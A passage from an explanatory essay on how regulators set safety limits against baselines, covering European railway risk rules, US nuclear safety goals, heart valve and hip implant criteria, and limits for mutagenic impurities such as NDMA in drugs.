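| Baseline | Deaths per billion train-km | One death allowed every… | Commuter's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB, Germany 2004–2009 | 8.1 | 34 years | 1 in 550,000 |
| GAMAB, Germany 2017–2021 | 2.7 | 100 years | 1 in 1.7 million |
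| GAMAB, Bulgaria 2004–2009 | 207 | 16 months | 1 in 21,000 |
| GAMAB, Bulgaria 2017–2021 | 24 | 11 years | 1 in 180,000 |
| MEM | 44 | 6 years | 1 in 100,000 |

In Germany, GAMAB is the stricter rule in both periods. In Bulgaria, MEM was stricter by a factor of nearly five on the older figures, but GAMAB is stricter on the newer ones. Of the 26 countries the agency assesses, MEM would have been stricter in eleven on the 2004–2009 figures and in none on the 2017–2021 figures. Railways have become safer while MEM's limit has stayed fixed, so MEM no longer constrains a line like this one.

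MEM can still matter in other cases. If the German line used its savings on level crossings to justify more danger on board, it would satisfy GAMAB at 76 passenger deaths per billion train-kilometres, but the commuter's yearly risk would be about 1 in 59,000, which is above the MEM limit. MEM also limits the total risk of someone who travels very long distances every day, whereas GAMAB, measured per kilometre, does not. MEM also provides a limit for a transport system that has no close relative in service, for which GAMAB has no baseline.

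EU law doesn't impose either rule on every project. As Bianco and colleagues explain, a railway making a significant change can follow established codes of practice, compare the new system with a reference system, or estimate the risk explicitly. If it estimates the risk explicitly, it uses a limit such as MEM or one of the EU's design targets for technical failures.

### When the baseline moves

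Child mortality has also fallen. In the EU, children aged 5 to 14 now die from all causes at a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, about half the rate that MEM assumes. With the same 5% share, the limit would be 1 in 200,000 per year instead of 1 in 100,000. If only deaths from technology should count, and they make up a fifth of the total, the limit would be 1 in a million per year.

On the hypothetical line, the halved limit would be equivalent to 22 deaths per billion train-kilometres, and MEM would again be stricter than GAMAB in Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia.

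Whether regulators should update the limit depends on why they chose the baseline. If a railway should add no more than 5% to a child's risk of death, the printed limit is now too high, because it allows about 10%. But if the limit is meant only as a reasonable maximum, it's hard to see why a railway should have to buy better brakes because treatment for childhood leukaemia has improved. A fixed limit also gives designers a stable target for equipment that may stay in service for decades. Regulators who prefer a fixed limit should defend 1 in 100,000 directly, without relying on an outdated percentage.

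### The EU's reference values for each country

The EU applies an idea similar to GAMAB to whole national railways, comparing each one with its own past. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Common Safety Method on Common Safety Targets* states that the aim is to prevent safety performance from falling in any member state. Each country has *national reference values*, the maximum tolerable levels of risk for passengers, staff, level-crossing users, trespassers, other people and society as a whole.

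The unit is again deaths plus weighted serious injuries, usually per train-kilometre. For passengers there is a second value per passenger-kilometre, and a country needs to meet only one of the two. The current values use data from 2004 to 2009. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009) sets out the averaging:

**reference value = sum of (weight × yearly rate) ÷ sum of weights**

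**weight = 1 ÷ distance between that year's rate and the plain average**

Years close to the average therefore count much more than unusual years. The formula treats any distance smaller than 1% of the average as 1%, so that no year gets an infinite weight. The agency uses the same formula to calculate the recent five-year performance that it compares with the reference value.

The weighting greatly reduces the effect of a rare disaster on the average. If a country has four years without casualties and one year with a rate of 100, the plain average is 20 but the weighted average is 5.9. Luxembourg's passenger figures fit this pattern. Its rate for 2021 was 13.56 per billion train-kilometres and its weighted average for 2017–2021 was 0.80, which is what the formula gives if the other four years were zero. The plain average would have been 2.7. The weighting stops one bad accident from dominating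 a small country's record, but rare bad accidents account for much of the risk to passengers.

The EU-wide targets are looser still. For each group of people, the common target is the lower of the highest national value and ten times the European average. In practice the national values matter more, and they vary widely. The passenger value is 2.74 per billion train-kilometres for Ireland and 207 for Bulgaria, about 75 times as high. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 April 2012* (2012) set Bulgaria's value at 170, before the Commission amended the national values in 2013.

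The yearly assessment has four steps:

1. A country passes if either its latest year or its weighted five-year average is no higher than the reference value.
2. If both are higher, it passes if the average is within 20% of the value. If it is not, the agency removes the worst single accident, provided that it was more severe than any in the baseline data, and calculates again.
3. For a country that still fails, the agency checks whether this is its first failure in three years.
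4. The agency then checks whether the number of significant accidents per train-kilometre has risen by more than chance would explain.

The possible results are acceptable performance, a "possible deterioration" and a "probable deterioration". After a possible deterioration, the country must send the Commission an explanation. After a probable one, it must also submit a safety improvement plan, if appropriate.

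Several of these steps favour the country. In the 2023 assessment, Sweden's average for railway staff was 9.32 against a reference value of 2.86, but Sweden passed because no member of staff was killed or seriously injured in a significant accident in 2021. There is a case for removing an exceptional accident, since one crash may be weak evidence of the general state of a railway, but the baseline still includes its worst accident.

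In the fourteen assessments published up to 2023, only Slovakia received a final finding of deterioration for passengers, in 2011 and 2013. The 2023 assessment found possible deterioration for "other people" in Czechia, Germany, Portugal and Slovakia, and for staff in Slovakia. These findings are hard to interpret because the numbers are small and the old values came from a different data source, which sometimes assigned accidents to different groups.

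The agency strongly recommended new reference values in the 2023 report, because a country that had improved greatly since 2009 could become less safe for several years without being flagged. In the median country, the passenger risk for 2017–2021 was about a sixth of the reference value, so the risk could have risen about sixfold and the country would still have passed. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025) still used the second set of values, and the page for its *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2026) lists outdated values as a known weakness.

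### The US nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also used everyday mortality as a baseline. In a 1986 policy statement, it set two goals for people living near a nuclear power plant. For those within about a mile, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For those within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

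In the 1980s, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals were therefore 1 in 2 million per year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 per year for cancer. The accident goal has a baseline two and a half times higher than MEM's, but it is twenty times stricter because it permits 0.1% of the baseline instead of 5%.

The commission has not recalculated these figures, and the accident baseline, unlike Europe's child mortality, has risen. In the early 2020s, more than 6 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, largely because of drug overdoses. An automatic update would have loosened the accident goal by a fifth or more, although people living near reactors have not agreed to accept more risk because of overdose deaths. A regulator who wants a baseline to reflect progress could allow it to move only downwards, or exclude causes of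 death unrelated to the technology.

Despite their precision, the goals are also a statement of policy, not a binding licensing limit. In October 2024, the commission proposed Part 53, a new licensing rule for advanced reactors, and left the two goals out of its requirements. Applicants would instead propose their own measures of overall plant risk for the commission to approve. This would give designers of unusual reactors more freedom, but two reactors could then face different thresholds.

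### How the thresholds fared in use

All of these numbers have lasted for many years, but in most cases that is little evidence of their merit. MEM has lasted partly because the risk on passenger railways is usually well below it. The EU's reference values have lasted even though the agency that applies them wants to replace them. The evidence is stronger for the nuclear goals, because the commission kept using them as a benchmark for judging plants, but the 2024 proposal treats them as optional.

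Every European country assessed met its reference value for passenger risk in 2023, most of them easily, but the test was too weak to identify the railway most in need of attention. Greece had the highest passenger risk of all 26 countries in 2017–2021, at 35 per billion train-kilometres, and passed because its own reference value was 55. Its risk was four times Germany's reference value. In February 2023, a month before the agency published this result, two trains collided at Tempi, and amyna.news' *HARSIA full Report for Tempi rail accident* (2025) puts the death toll at 57. The crash was too recent to be included in that year's data. However, in The Greek Herald's *Safety warnings issued since 2014 about Greece’s railways, European agency says*, the agency's director, Josef Doppelbauer, said Greece had ranked among the countries with high death rates for years, a warning that the comparison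 with Greece's own past did not give.

Spain is a similar case. In July 2013, a derailment near Santiago de Compostela killed about 80 people. In the assessment using data up to 2013, Spain failed the second step for passengers but received no final finding of deterioration. Either removing the worst accident or the later steps could have cleared it.

The nuclear goals are much harder to check by counting deaths. If 10,000 people live within a mile of a plant, the accident goal allows one death in 200 years. Regulators have to rely on calculated risks instead, and Knochenhauer and colleagues note that these can change a lot, usually upwards, as analysts extend their models and revise their data. A plant's calculated risk can therefore move closer to the limit without any change to the plant.

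The railway baselines included the causes of the worst harms. Collisions and derailments were in the old records, so Tempi and Santiago exposed weaknesses in the averaging and the choice of comparison rather than an unknown danger. The two American nuclear goals, however, don't cover lost homes or deaths caused by evacuation. The accident at Fukushima in 2011 caused no deaths from acute radiation sickness, but it forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, and some hospital patients died in the evacuation.

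## Using earlier medical devices as the baseline

Regulators of medical devices have drawn on earlier products in two ways. For replacement heart valves, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the average complication rate of older valves as its baseline. For many other devices, including most hip implants, it accepts evidence that the new device is similar to one already on sale, without requiring anyone to state how often either device fails. Britain has a numeric limit for hip implants, but set it before anyone could check whether hospitals were meeting it.

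### Complication rates of older heart valves

A surgeon can replace a failing heart valve with a mechanical valve or one made from animal tissue. Either kind can cause clots, leaks and infections for as long as it is in place. In *The Story of OPC*, Grunkemeier (2023), a statistician who helped develop the US criteria, recounts how they began. At a workshop in June 1993, the FDA proposed that manufacturers test new valves in randomised trials. The manufacturers' association wanted instead to compare each new valve with the complication rates of earlier valves, and called those rates *objective performance criteria*. The FDA added these criteria to its guidance the following year.

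The FDA pooled published studies with data from manufacturers' earlier applications, covering more than 10,000 patients and 45,000 valve-years. A valve-year is one valve in one patient for one year. Only complications more than a month after surgery count, since earlier ones often result from the operation itself:

**rate (% per year) = late complications ÷ valve-years × 100**

The formula treats the risk as constant, so 100 patients followed for eight years count the same as 800 patients followed for one.

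Klautz, Kappetein and colleagues (2017) present the baselines for tissue valves at twice their original values in *Safety, effectiveness and haemodynamic performance of a new stented aortic valve bioprosthesis*, a trial of the Avalus valve.

| Late complication | Baseline (% per year) | Limit (% per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Thromboembolism (a clot travels and blocks a blood vessel) | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Valve thrombosis (a clot forms on the valve) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
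| All bleeding | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Major bleeding | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| All leaks around the valve | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Major leaks around the valve | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Endocarditis (infection of the valve) | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A manufacturer had to show, with 95% confidence, that the new valve's rate for each complication was less than twice the baseline. This margin of 2 makes the limit looser than the baseline. The cardiologist Bernard Gersh and colleagues, who had proposed this rule, called its criteria "arbitrary".

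The French railway rule limits only the total risk, but the valve rule limits each complication separately, so a manufacturer can't offset a poor bleeding record with a good clotting record. Doctors can trade some complications for others. For example, a higher dose of blood thinner prevents clots but causes bleeding.

### Where the 800 valve-years come from

A trial has to be large enough to distinguish an average valve from one that is twice as dangerous. According to Grunkemeier, it must have a 5% chance of passing a valve whose true rate is twice the baseline and an 80% chance of passing one whose true rate equals the baseline. For a baseline of 1.2% per year, he puts the minimum trial size at 800 valve-years.

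In 800 valve-years, a valve with the baseline rate would cause 9.6 infections on average, and a valve with twice the rate would cause 19.2. Suppose a valve passes if it causes 12 infections or fewer. Because the number of infections varies by chance, the valve with twice the baseline rate would pass about 6% of the time and the valve with the baseline rate about 83% of the time, which is close to both requirements.

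A standard approximation gives the trial size for other baselines and margins:

**valve-years ≈ (1.645 × √margin + 0.84)² ÷ (baseline × (margin − 1)²)**

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. With a baseline of 0.012, the result is about 840 for a margin of 2 and about 2,700 for a margin of 1.5. The looser margin therefore partly serves to keep trials affordable, but it also means that a valve causing 50% more infections than average would pass the 12-infection test about a third of the time.

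The minimum is also large enough only for complications with a baseline of about 1.2% or more. For valve thrombosis, with a baseline of 0.2%, the formula gives about 5,000 valve-years. A trial of 800 valve-years can show that a valve is below the limit of 0.4% per year only if no thrombosis occurs, and an average valve would have only a one-in-five chance of that result. Klautz and colleagues counted the Avalus as passing because nobody had a thrombosis in 405 late valve-years, but the usual 95% upper bound for such a result is about 0.7% per year, well above the limit.

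### The current standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the criteria in its heart valve standard, ISO 5840, in 2005, and later revised them using studies published from 1999 to 2012, which covered about 247,000 patient-years. ISO dropped the criteria for all bleeding and all leaks, kept the other five, lowered every baseline and gave separate values for the aortic and mitral positions. It also relaxed the statistical test, so the observed rate now only has to be below twice the baseline, without any allowance for chance.

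*Safety, Effectiveness, and Hemodynamic Performance of the Bovine Pericardium Organic Valvular Bioprosthesis* (Rösler, Lucchese and colleagues, 2023) gives the revised values for tissue valves, again doubled. The table converts both versions of the rule into the largest number of complications that an aortic tissue valve can cause in 800 valve-years and still pass. With the 1994 rule's limit, a valve with twice the baseline rate has roughly a 5% chance of passing.

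| Late complication | 1994 baseline | Revised baseline | Most events allowed, 1994 | Most events allowed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thromboembolism | 2.5 | 1.5 | 29 | 23 |
| Endocarditis | 1.2 | 0.5 | 12 | 7 |
| Major bleeding | 0.9 | 0.6 | 8 | 9 |
| Major leak | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Valve thrombosis | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Every baseline fell by at least a third, but the test became clearly stricter for only two of the five complications, and for major bleeding it became slightly looser. A valve whose true rate of one complication is twice the average now passes that part of the test about half the time, compared with about 5% before.

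*Cardiovascular Implants* (2022), the Bureau of Indian Standards' national version, contains the text of the 2021 edition. It recommends the criteria for new valves that are based on established designs. For valves with materials or flow patterns not yet tested in patients, it recommends that manufacturers consider a randomised trial. A trial needs at least 150 patients for each valve position and 800 patient-years in total, and manufacturers must normally follow the patients for at least ten years after surgery. According to the standard, 800 patient-years provide adequate statistical power for only two of the complications, thromboembolism and, in mechanical valves, major bleeding.

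Head, Mylotte and colleagues (2016), in *Considerations and recommendations for the introduction of objective performance criteria*, made a similar distinction for heart valves that a doctor inserts through a blood vessel. They recommended fixed criteria for new versions of these valves in patients at high surgical risk, but still wanted randomised trials, at least provisionally, for lower-risk patients and new uses. A baseline from frail patients would be a poor guide to how the valves perform in healthier ones.

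### When the patients differ from the baseline

The Avalus trial shows a weakness of comparing a new valve with past averages. Major bleeding occurred at 2.7% per year, three times the baseline and well above the limit of 1.8%. Klautz and colleagues suggested that blood thinners patients were taking for other conditions, along with the short follow-up, might explain the high rate. That is plausible, but the trial had no comparison group to confirm it. In a randomised trial, patients with the older valve would have been taking the same drugs.

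The FDA can treat a missed criterion as a reason to ask for an explanation. It approved an Edwards mitral valve even though bleeding exceeded the criterion, because the bleeding did not appear to come from the device, according to *Edwards Pericardial Mitral Bioprosthesis, Model 11000M*, Innolitics' summary of the FDA's file. This flexibility is reasonable when drugs cause most of the bleeding, but it makes the limit less firm than the statistics suggest.

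The same criteria apply to very different patients. The Avalus patients were 70 on average. *Long-term evaluation of TTK Chitra™ heart valve prosthesis* (Varma, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2022) reports on patients who were 36 on average, many of whom had valves damaged by rheumatic fever. The Chitra, an Indian mechanical valve, had a lower thromboembolism rate than the baseline, at 0.7% against 1.6% for aortic valves and 1.5% against 2.2% for mitral valves. It may be a very good valve, but the patients' youth could account for some of the difference.

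A low rate can also come from poor counting. Rösler and colleagues reviewed hospital records for a Brazilian tissue valve and listed no late thromboembolism in 834 patient-years, when an average valve would have caused about 12 cases. The same study lists late strokes among mitral patients, so it seems likelier that events were missed or classified differently than that the valve almost never causes clots. The valve exceeded the thrombosis limit, but only because of a single case, which the researchers called isolated. That description is reasonable, since even an average valve has about a one in four chance of causing at least one thrombosis in 800 valve-years.

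### The Silzone valve

In the late 1990s, St. Jude Medical sold a version of its established mechanical valve with silver on the sewing cuff, the fabric ring that surgeons stitch to the heart. The silver, called Silzone, was meant to kill bacteria and prevent endocarditis. Since the rest of the valve was unchanged, the FDA approved Silzone as a supplement to the existing valve's approval, as reported in Medtech Insight's *St. Jude's AVERT Trial Data Induce Recall Of Silzone-Coated Heart Valve*. The coated valve therefore never had to meet the objective performance criteria.

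The argument from similarity covered the heart valve's hinges, discs and blood flow, which all had a long record. The one new feature was the silver in the cuff, where a leak would start. Heart tissue has to grow into the cuff to seal it, and silver that is toxic to bacteria can also be toxic to the cells that form the seal.

St. Jude began a randomised trial, AVERT, to show that the coating reduced infections. The trial was to enrol 4,400 patients, half of whom would receive the ordinary valve. *Consumer Alert* (2000), a notice from the law firm Robins Kaplan, reports that the trial had 792 patients by January 2000 and that surgeons had removed eight Silzone valves because of leaks. The independent board monitoring the trial judged this unacceptable and on 21 January advised the company to suspend enrolment. St. Jude then recalled the valve. About 36,000 people had received one by then,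 according to Cooley, Hetzer and colleagues (2002).

After an average of two and a half years of follow-up, 15 of 403 Silzone patients had had a major leak unrelated to infection, compared with 6 of 404 with the ordinary valve. The yearly rates were about 1.5% and 0.6%. The ordinary valve's rate was at the FDA's baseline for major leaks, and Silzone's was above the limit of 1.2%, although a few of these leaks may have occurred in the first month, which the criteria exclude. Grunkemeier likewise reports that the one approved valve to leave the market over complications after surgery had been approved as a supplement and so bypassed the criteria, and that a later analysis found it would have failed them.

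At a major-leak rate of 1.5% per year, Silzone would have had only about a 1% chance of passing the 1994 leak test in a trial of 800 valve-years. But the ordinary valve, at 0.6%, would have failed about half the time, so a regulator who applied the criteria rigidly would also have rejected many good valves. The randomised comparison distinguished the two valves much better.

### Similarity without a number

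Most medical devices that need a US review before sale go through a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show *substantial equivalence* to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, in a chain of comparisons that can go back to devices sold before May 1976, when the modern US rules for devices began.

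Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, explain that the FDA never assessed the safety and effectiveness of many predicate devices. Equivalence to one of them means only that the new device seems no worse than a device whose own performance may be unknown. A manufacturer can also cite a predicate that its maker has recalled, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court ruled against it.

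The margin is nominally 1, but there is no base rate to apply it to. A reviewer can compare the shape, material and strength of two hip implants without knowing how many patients needed another operation.

Ardaugh and colleagues traced the predicates of the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy in which a large metal ball turns in a shallow metal cup. They found 95 devices in its ancestry. Part of the chain is visible in public records:

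1. The FDA cleared the ASR XL system in July 2008. ICIJ's *Device Recall DePuy ASR XL Acetabular Cup System*, from a database kept by investigative journalists, includes DePuy's description of a submission as a "line extension" of its cups.
2. The FDA had cleared an earlier ASR cup in August 2005. In the summary reproduced by Innolitics (2005), DePuy claims equivalence to its own Pinnacle metal liners and to Wright Medical's Transcend, among other devices.
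3. Those devices had predicates of their own, in branches that led back to hips from before 1976.

Small differences can accumulate along such a chain. If each of ten successive devices failed 7% more often than the one before, laboratory comparisons would probably miss each increase, but the last device would fail about twice as often as the original. A new device can also combine features that have each appeared in a predicate but never together. The ASR's shallow cup made it easier for the ball to press on the rim and wear off metal particles, which damaged the surrounding tissue.

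In August 2010, DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide after about 93,000 operations. It cited data from the joint registry for England and Wales, in which about 13% of patients with the ASR XL had needed repeat surgery, called a revision, within five years. The figure was about 12% for the related ASR resurfacing implant, which caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it.

The argument for the 510(k) route is that most new devices are minor variations on older ones. If the manufacturer of a bone screw had to run a trial of hundreds of patients before changing the thread, it would probably keep the old thread. The record of similar devices can also be better evidence than a small trial. But this argument depends on someone having checked that record, which the route doesn't require. Silzone reached patients by a stricter route but shows the same weakness. In both cases the new feature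 caused the harm, so similarity to older devices in other respects did not protect patients.

### The British limit for hip implants

In 2000, the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England and Wales, set a benchmark for hip implants that no more than 10% of patients should need revision surgery within ten years. A newer implant could qualify with at least three years of results consistent with that rate.

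At first nobody could check the benchmark nationally. In 2003 a member of parliament asked how many patients had needed revisions within three, five and ten years. The minister could not answer because hospital statistics did not identify individual patients (Hansard 2003, the parliamentary record). A hospital could count its revisions, but nobody could use national statistics to link each one to the original operation, which might have taken place at another hospital.

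The National Joint Registry, which began in 2003, made that link. It recorded who received which implant and when, and whether the patient later had a revision. Researchers can use such data to estimate a ten-year rate even though many patients have not had their implant for ten years. For each year after surgery, they divide the number of revisions by the number of patients still being followed with their original implant. If *r*₁ is the result for the first year, *r*₂ for the second and so on:

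**ten-year revision rate = 1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*₁₀)**

A constant revision rate of 1% per year gives a cumulative rate of 9.6% at ten years, just inside the original benchmark, while 0.5% per year gives 4.9%. The ASR XL's cumulative rate of 13% at five years corresponds to about 2.7% per year.

Patients who die can no longer have a revision, which complicates the estimate. The formula gives the revision rate that would apply if nobody died. The share of patients who actually have a revision is lower, especially among the elderly. A benchmark therefore has to specify which figure it uses, or manufacturers of implants for older patients could choose the lower one.

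Researchers used both methods on 239,000 patient records to help set a new benchmark. For four of the five common types of hip replacement they studied, the estimated revision rate at ten years was 4% or less. The old limit allowed more than twice that, so a clearly inferior implant could have met it. In 2014, NICE's *Total hip replacement and resurfacing arthroplasty for end-stage arthritis of the hip* recommended implants only if their actual or projected revision rate was 5% or less at ten years. That limit is 1.25 times a baseline of 4%, a much tighter margin than the factor of 2 used for heart valves. Such a tight margin is practical because the registry can follow far more patients than a manufacturer could enrol in a trial.

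The comparison is weakest when it relies on projected rates. If an implant needs revision in 0.5% of patients per year for three years, and then in 2% per year as wear damages the tissue, a straight projection from the first three years gives a ten-year revision rate of about 5%, but the real rate would be 14.5%. A manufacturer with a new design has only early results, and new designs are the most likely to fail in unfamiliar ways.

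The benchmark also controls purchasing, not entry to the market. According to NICE, a panel of experts assesses the evidence and the health service publishes a list of implants that meet the standard. Manufacturers did not have to submit their products, and in 2011 the panel identified 65 products without a rating. The 10% benchmark did not keep the ASR out of British hospitals, although it was in force throughout the years surgeons implanted it there. But the registry later supplied the figures that DePuy cited in the recall.

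### How the baselines fared in use

Better data prompted regulators to tighten both numeric baselines as devices improved. The EU's railway agency has so far only recommended doing the same with its own reference values. The 510(k) route is still in use and has no numeric baseline to tighten. According to Medtech Insight's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips*, the ASR's critics wanted metal-on-metal hips to go through full approval. In 2016 the FDA required this for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, but it did not change the principle of equivalence.

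Grunkemeier counts Silzone's withdrawal as the only one of its kind among valves. This suggests good results in service, but withdrawals are a crude measure because a mediocre valve can stay on sale for decades. The evidence for hips is more direct because the registry measures the same rate that the benchmark limits. However, in one analysis of registry data, only 26 combinations of cup and stem had at least 500 patients still under observation after ten years, and researchers could not show that most combinations matched the best current results. 510(k) devices have no stated rate to compare the results with.

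The valve criteria omit the gradual wear of tissue valves, a gap that the hip benchmark avoids. Tissue valves often wear out after ten years or more, so a constant yearly rate would describe the wear badly, and trials are too short to observe it. Innolitics' *MITROFLOW AORTIC PERICARDIAL HEART VALVE* (2007) records an average follow-up of 14.4 months per patient in the study behind the FDA's approval of the Mitroflow tissue valve, although the total of 836 patient-years was above the usual minimum.

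The Trifecta, another tissue valve, shows that a valve could meet every criterion on the list and still wear out too soon. A large comparison cited in *Eight‐year outcomes of aortic valve replacement with the Carpentier‐Edwards PERIMOUNT Magna Ease* found that its performance declined over five years and that surgeons had to remove it for deterioration more often than an older valve. The manufacturer discontinued it in 2023, after the FDA had warned doctors about early deterioration.

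The hip benchmark counts revisions for any reason, expected or not, including loosening, infection, fracture and tissue damage from metal particles. It misses patients who live with a painful implant because they are too frail for another operation. Still, counting every revision let the registry detect the ASR's failure without anyone first having to list metal debris as a hazard.

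## Using similar chemicals to set limits for impurities in drugs

Nobody can count the cancers caused by traces of an unwanted chemical in a blood-pressure tablet the way a joint registry counts failed hip implants, because the cancers would appear years later, in a population where more than one person in three develops cancer anyway. Most such impurities also lack long-term animal studies. Regulators therefore use the range of potencies among tested chemicals to estimate how potent an untested one could be. Toxicologists call the resulting limit on daily intake a *threshold of toxicological concern*.

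The tested chemicals are the reference class, and they are used only to estimate how much harm each microgram (µg, a millionth of a gram) might do. The regulator separately chooses the norm, which is the extra lifetime risk of cancer it will accept.

### From animal tumours to a daily limit

The calculation for chemicals that may cause cancer has five steps:

1. Toxicologists collect experiments in which rats or mice received a chemical for most of their lives, usually two years.
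2. For each chemical that caused tumours, they calculate the *TD50*, the daily dose that gives half the animals tumours. They use the most sensitive species and the part of the body where tumours appear most readily.
3. They draw a straight line from the TD50 down to zero, so that a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. A risk of one in a million is 500,000 times smaller than a risk of one in two, so the matching dose is the TD50 divided by 500,000.
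4. They rank the chemicals by this low-risk dose and choose a percentile, so that the limit protects against all but the most potent few.
5. The regulator decides what lifetime risk to accept. Because the line is straight, accepting ten times the risk raises the limit tenfold.

For a single chemical with good animal data, nobody needs the percentile. At an accepted risk of 1 in 100,000, the formula is:

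**daily limit = TD50 ÷ 50,000 × body weight**

ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), usually known as M7, calculates a limit for ethylene oxide, a gas used in chemical manufacturing. ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common rules. The TD50 of ethylene oxide is 21.3 mg per kilogram of body weight in rats and 63.7 mg in mice. The rat figure gives a limit of 21.3 µg a day for a person who weighs 50 kg. The mouse figure would have given a limit about three times as high.

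*Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety* describes how Munro and co-workers set limits for harms other than cancer. They took animal studies of 613 chemicals and sorted the chemicals into three classes by structure. For each class, they found the 5th percentile of the highest doses that had caused no observed effect and divided it by a safety factor of 100. The resulting limits were 1,800, 540 and 90 µg a day. About one chemical in twenty in each class is more toxic than the percentile allows for, and only the safety factor protects people from those chemicals.

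For cancer, the percentile also depends on how many untested chemicals cause cancer. Suppose that 10% do, and that 40% of those are potent enough to exceed the accepted risk at the proposed limit. Then 4% of untested chemicals would exceed that risk, compared with 40% if all of them were carcinogens.

### From food packaging to medicines

In 1995 the FDA exempted some substances that seep from packaging into food from its usual safety review if they made up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of the diet. An adult eats and drinks about 3 kg a day, so this allows 1.5 µg a day. The accepted lifetime risk was one in a million. The exemption did not cover chemicals that had caused cancer or whose structure suggested they might.

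In 2004 a group led by the Dutch toxicologist Robert Kroes proposed a limit ten times lower, 0.15 µg a day, for chemicals whose structure suggests that they damage DNA. Drug regulators then accepted ten times the risk, 1 in 100,000, which brought the limit back to 1.5 µg, the same as for packaging. The packaging limit applies to chemicals with no sign of causing cancer, but the drug limit applies to *mutagens*, which cause mutations by damaging DNA, and to untested chemicals that resemble them.

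ICH justifies accepting the higher risk by pointing to the drug's benefit to patients. It keeps the risk at about 1 in a million in early clinical trials, before anyone has shown that the drug works, and moves to 1 in 100,000 for later trials and marketed drugs. This reasoning is similar to Starr's finding that people accept more risk for more benefit. But patients benefit from the drug, not from the impurity, so the argument holds only if removing the impurity would make the drug harder to supply.

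Below the limit, ICH does not ask manufacturers to make the impurity as low as reasonably practicable, or to look for a cleaner way of making the drug. If they can't get below the limit, they may ask for a higher one once the level is as low as reasonably practicable and the benefits justify it. In British safety law, by contrast, the duty to keep reducing risk applies mainly below the upper limit.

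ICH sets higher daily limits for shorter treatments because it assumes that the total dose determines the risk. A daily intake of 1.5 µg for 70 years adds up to 38.3 mg. ICH allows 10 µg a day for treatments of one to ten years, 20 µg for one to twelve months and 120 µg for up to a month. The limits for the two shortest periods are well below what they would be if the 38.3 mg were spread over the treatment, which for one month would be about 1,270 µg a day. In 2023 ICH moved HIV drugs from the 10 µg group to the 1.5 µg group, because treatment had improved and patients now take them for decades.

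The allowable risk is divided very little among the impurities in a drug or among the drugs a patient takes. Two untested mutagens in the same drug may each reach 1.5 µg a day. With three or more, the total for lifelong treatment may not exceed 5 µg a day, which corresponds to a theoretical risk of about 3 in 100,000. These limits apply to each drug separately, so a patient who takes four drugs can receive four times the amount allowed for one.

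### The limit for NDMA

N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) belongs to the nitrosamines, a family of chemicals that form when nitrites react with compounds called amines. Where animal cancer data exist, the manufacturer has to use them instead of the general limit, as *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* explains. NDMA's TD50 in rats is 0.0959 mg per kilogram a day. The calculation is:

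0.0959 mg/kg ÷ 50,000 = 0.00000192 mg/kg, or 1.92 nanograms (ng) per kilogram

1.92 ng/kg × 50 kg = 96 ng, or 0.096 µg a day

This is the FDA's limit for NDMA. The NHS's *Analysis of N-nitrosodimethylamine NDMA Levels in Recalled Valsartan in the US* gives the FDA's estimate that a lifetime at this intake would cause less than one extra cancer per 100,000 people. The general limit of 1.5 µg a day is about 16 times as high. The table shows what the straight line predicts if people took that amount of chemicals with different potencies. NDEA is a close relative of NDMA.

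| Chemical | TD50 (mg/kg a day) | Its own limit (µg a day) | Predicted extra cancers per 100,000 people at 1.5 µg a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene oxide | 21.3 | 21.3 | 0.07 |
| Chemical matching the general limit | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| NDMA | 0.0959 | 0.096 | 16 |
| NDEA | 0.0265 | 0.0265 | 57 |

The guideline assumes a body weight of 60 kg for the general limit and 50 kg for the others, but this small inconsistency affects the limits less than the choice of animal study does. Roper, Griffin and colleagues cite published limits of 96 to 145 ng for NDMA and 26.5 to 62 ng for NDEA in *Using N-nitrosodiethanolamine (NDELA) and N-nitrosopiperidine (NPIP) transgenic rodent gene mutation data*.

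Kroes's group had found that a few families of chemicals were far more potent than the rest, and called them the *cohort of concern*. ICH's version consists of nitrosamines and other N-nitroso compounds, chemicals resembling aflatoxin (a mould poison), and alkyl-azoxy compounds. ICH excludes these from its general limit and asks for limits to be set case by case, usually from animal data on a closely related chemical. Most nitrosamines cause cancer in animals; *Tissue-specific mutagenicity of N-nitroso-methylphenylamine assayed by the transgenic rodent assay* reports that researchers classify only 18% of them as non-carcinogenic.

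A narrower reference class can also justify a looser limit. Fifteen simple alkyl chlorides, common in drug manufacture, have TD50 values from 36 to 1,810 mg per kilogram. Even the most potent of them is much weaker than the chemical assumed in setting the general limit, so ICH allows ten times that limit for the whole group.

### Valsartan

Valsartan is a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure. In mid-2018 regulators learned that valsartan made by the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai contained NDMA. The company had changed its manufacturing process in 2012. A solvent in the new process could release an amine, which reacted with nitrite to form NDMA.

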